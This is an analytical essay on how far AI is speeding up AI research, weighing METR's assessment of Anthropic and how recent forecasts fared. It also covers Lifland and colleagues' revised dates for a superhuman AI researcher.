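By that standard, METR's assessment of Anthropic is weaker evidence than the reaction to it suggests. The public version doesn't separate research labour from experimental compute, and the reports of uplift come from people who work with AI, so they don't measure what AI does alone. If Anthropic let METR publish how fast the company's experimental compute grew, the finding could rank much higher on the list.

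One list can't settle the disagreement between the groups at the workshop, since a sceptic could reject its weights. But if people from both groups agreed on such a list before the results came in, neither group could change the test afterwards. The later stages of the interval would be the hardest to predict. The list's author expects only weak evidence about diminishing returns before takeoff, because present progress reveals little about how hard it is to find ideas that nobody has tried.

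The author also expected reasonably decisive evidence by 2030. Lifland and colleagues now think AI will probably be able to replace human researchers in 2027. If they are right, the interval could be over before that evidence is available.

### How forecasts of acceleration have fared

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how much AI would speed up research. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) gave 8%. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Even the most aggressive forecast the AI Futures Project published, less than three months before METR's assessment, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November.

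The forecasts concerned different quantities, so they weren't all wrong to the same extent. The pilot's question was about a threefold acceleration, while METR's central estimate is a twofold acceleration at a single company. A doubling three years before the deadline makes 8% look low, but a tripling may still not happen, so it is too early to call either group's answer a mistake.

Greenblatt's forecast could also turn out to be right. METR considers an acceleration of 1.3 times possible, and if AI accounts for 80% of that increase, it has sped up progress by 1.24 times, which is within his range. At METR's central estimate, AI's contribution would be about 1.7 times, well above his range.

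The AI Futures Project made the clearest miss because it predicted the same quantity over a short period. A result with less than a 4% chance under a model is a good reason to distrust the model, but also a reason to check the measurement. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees with many of METR's conclusions, said it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

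AI may have become useful sooner than these forecasters expected, but that doesn't mean they overestimated the time from full automation to superhuman systems. Ideas could still be getting harder to find just as quickly as they assumed. The direction of the error also depends on the indicator. Lifland and colleagues put AI's effect on progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, but METR's task horizons are roughly a year behind it.

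Lifland and colleagues responded to the miss with several new estimates of when companies will have what they call a superhuman AI researcher. Roughly, they count a company as having one when it would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI, which is close to full automation.

| Method | Forecast date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 | Leaves out any further speed-up from automation |
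| Extend Anthropic's records of how much work AI leads | Late 2027 | Leaves out any further speed-up from automation |
| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | July to December 2027 | Depends on how much uplift there was a year earlier |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate |
| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Relies on a model that had found the estimate very unlikely |

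Most of the methods behind these dates depend on the same year of data from Anthropic, so the agreement among the dates is weaker evidence than it seems. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against expecting superintelligence that year.

The earliest date comes from filtering the AI Futures Model's runs, and it depends on the filter. If Lifland and colleagues also require runs to match their figure of 1.2 for May, the forecast date moves later, because runs that match both figures usually grow more slowly than runs that match only November's. More importantly, filtering corrects the model only if its equations are right and its parameters are wrong. If the equations are missing something, such as a growth spurt, the filter will select parameters that happen to reproduce the spurt, and the model will then project it forward. Lifland and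 colleagues looked for the source of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That forecast requires AI to go from automating research to surpassing experts in nearly every other field within months. Four of the five methods in the table were designed to estimate when that process will start. Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on the filtered model to forecast what follows.
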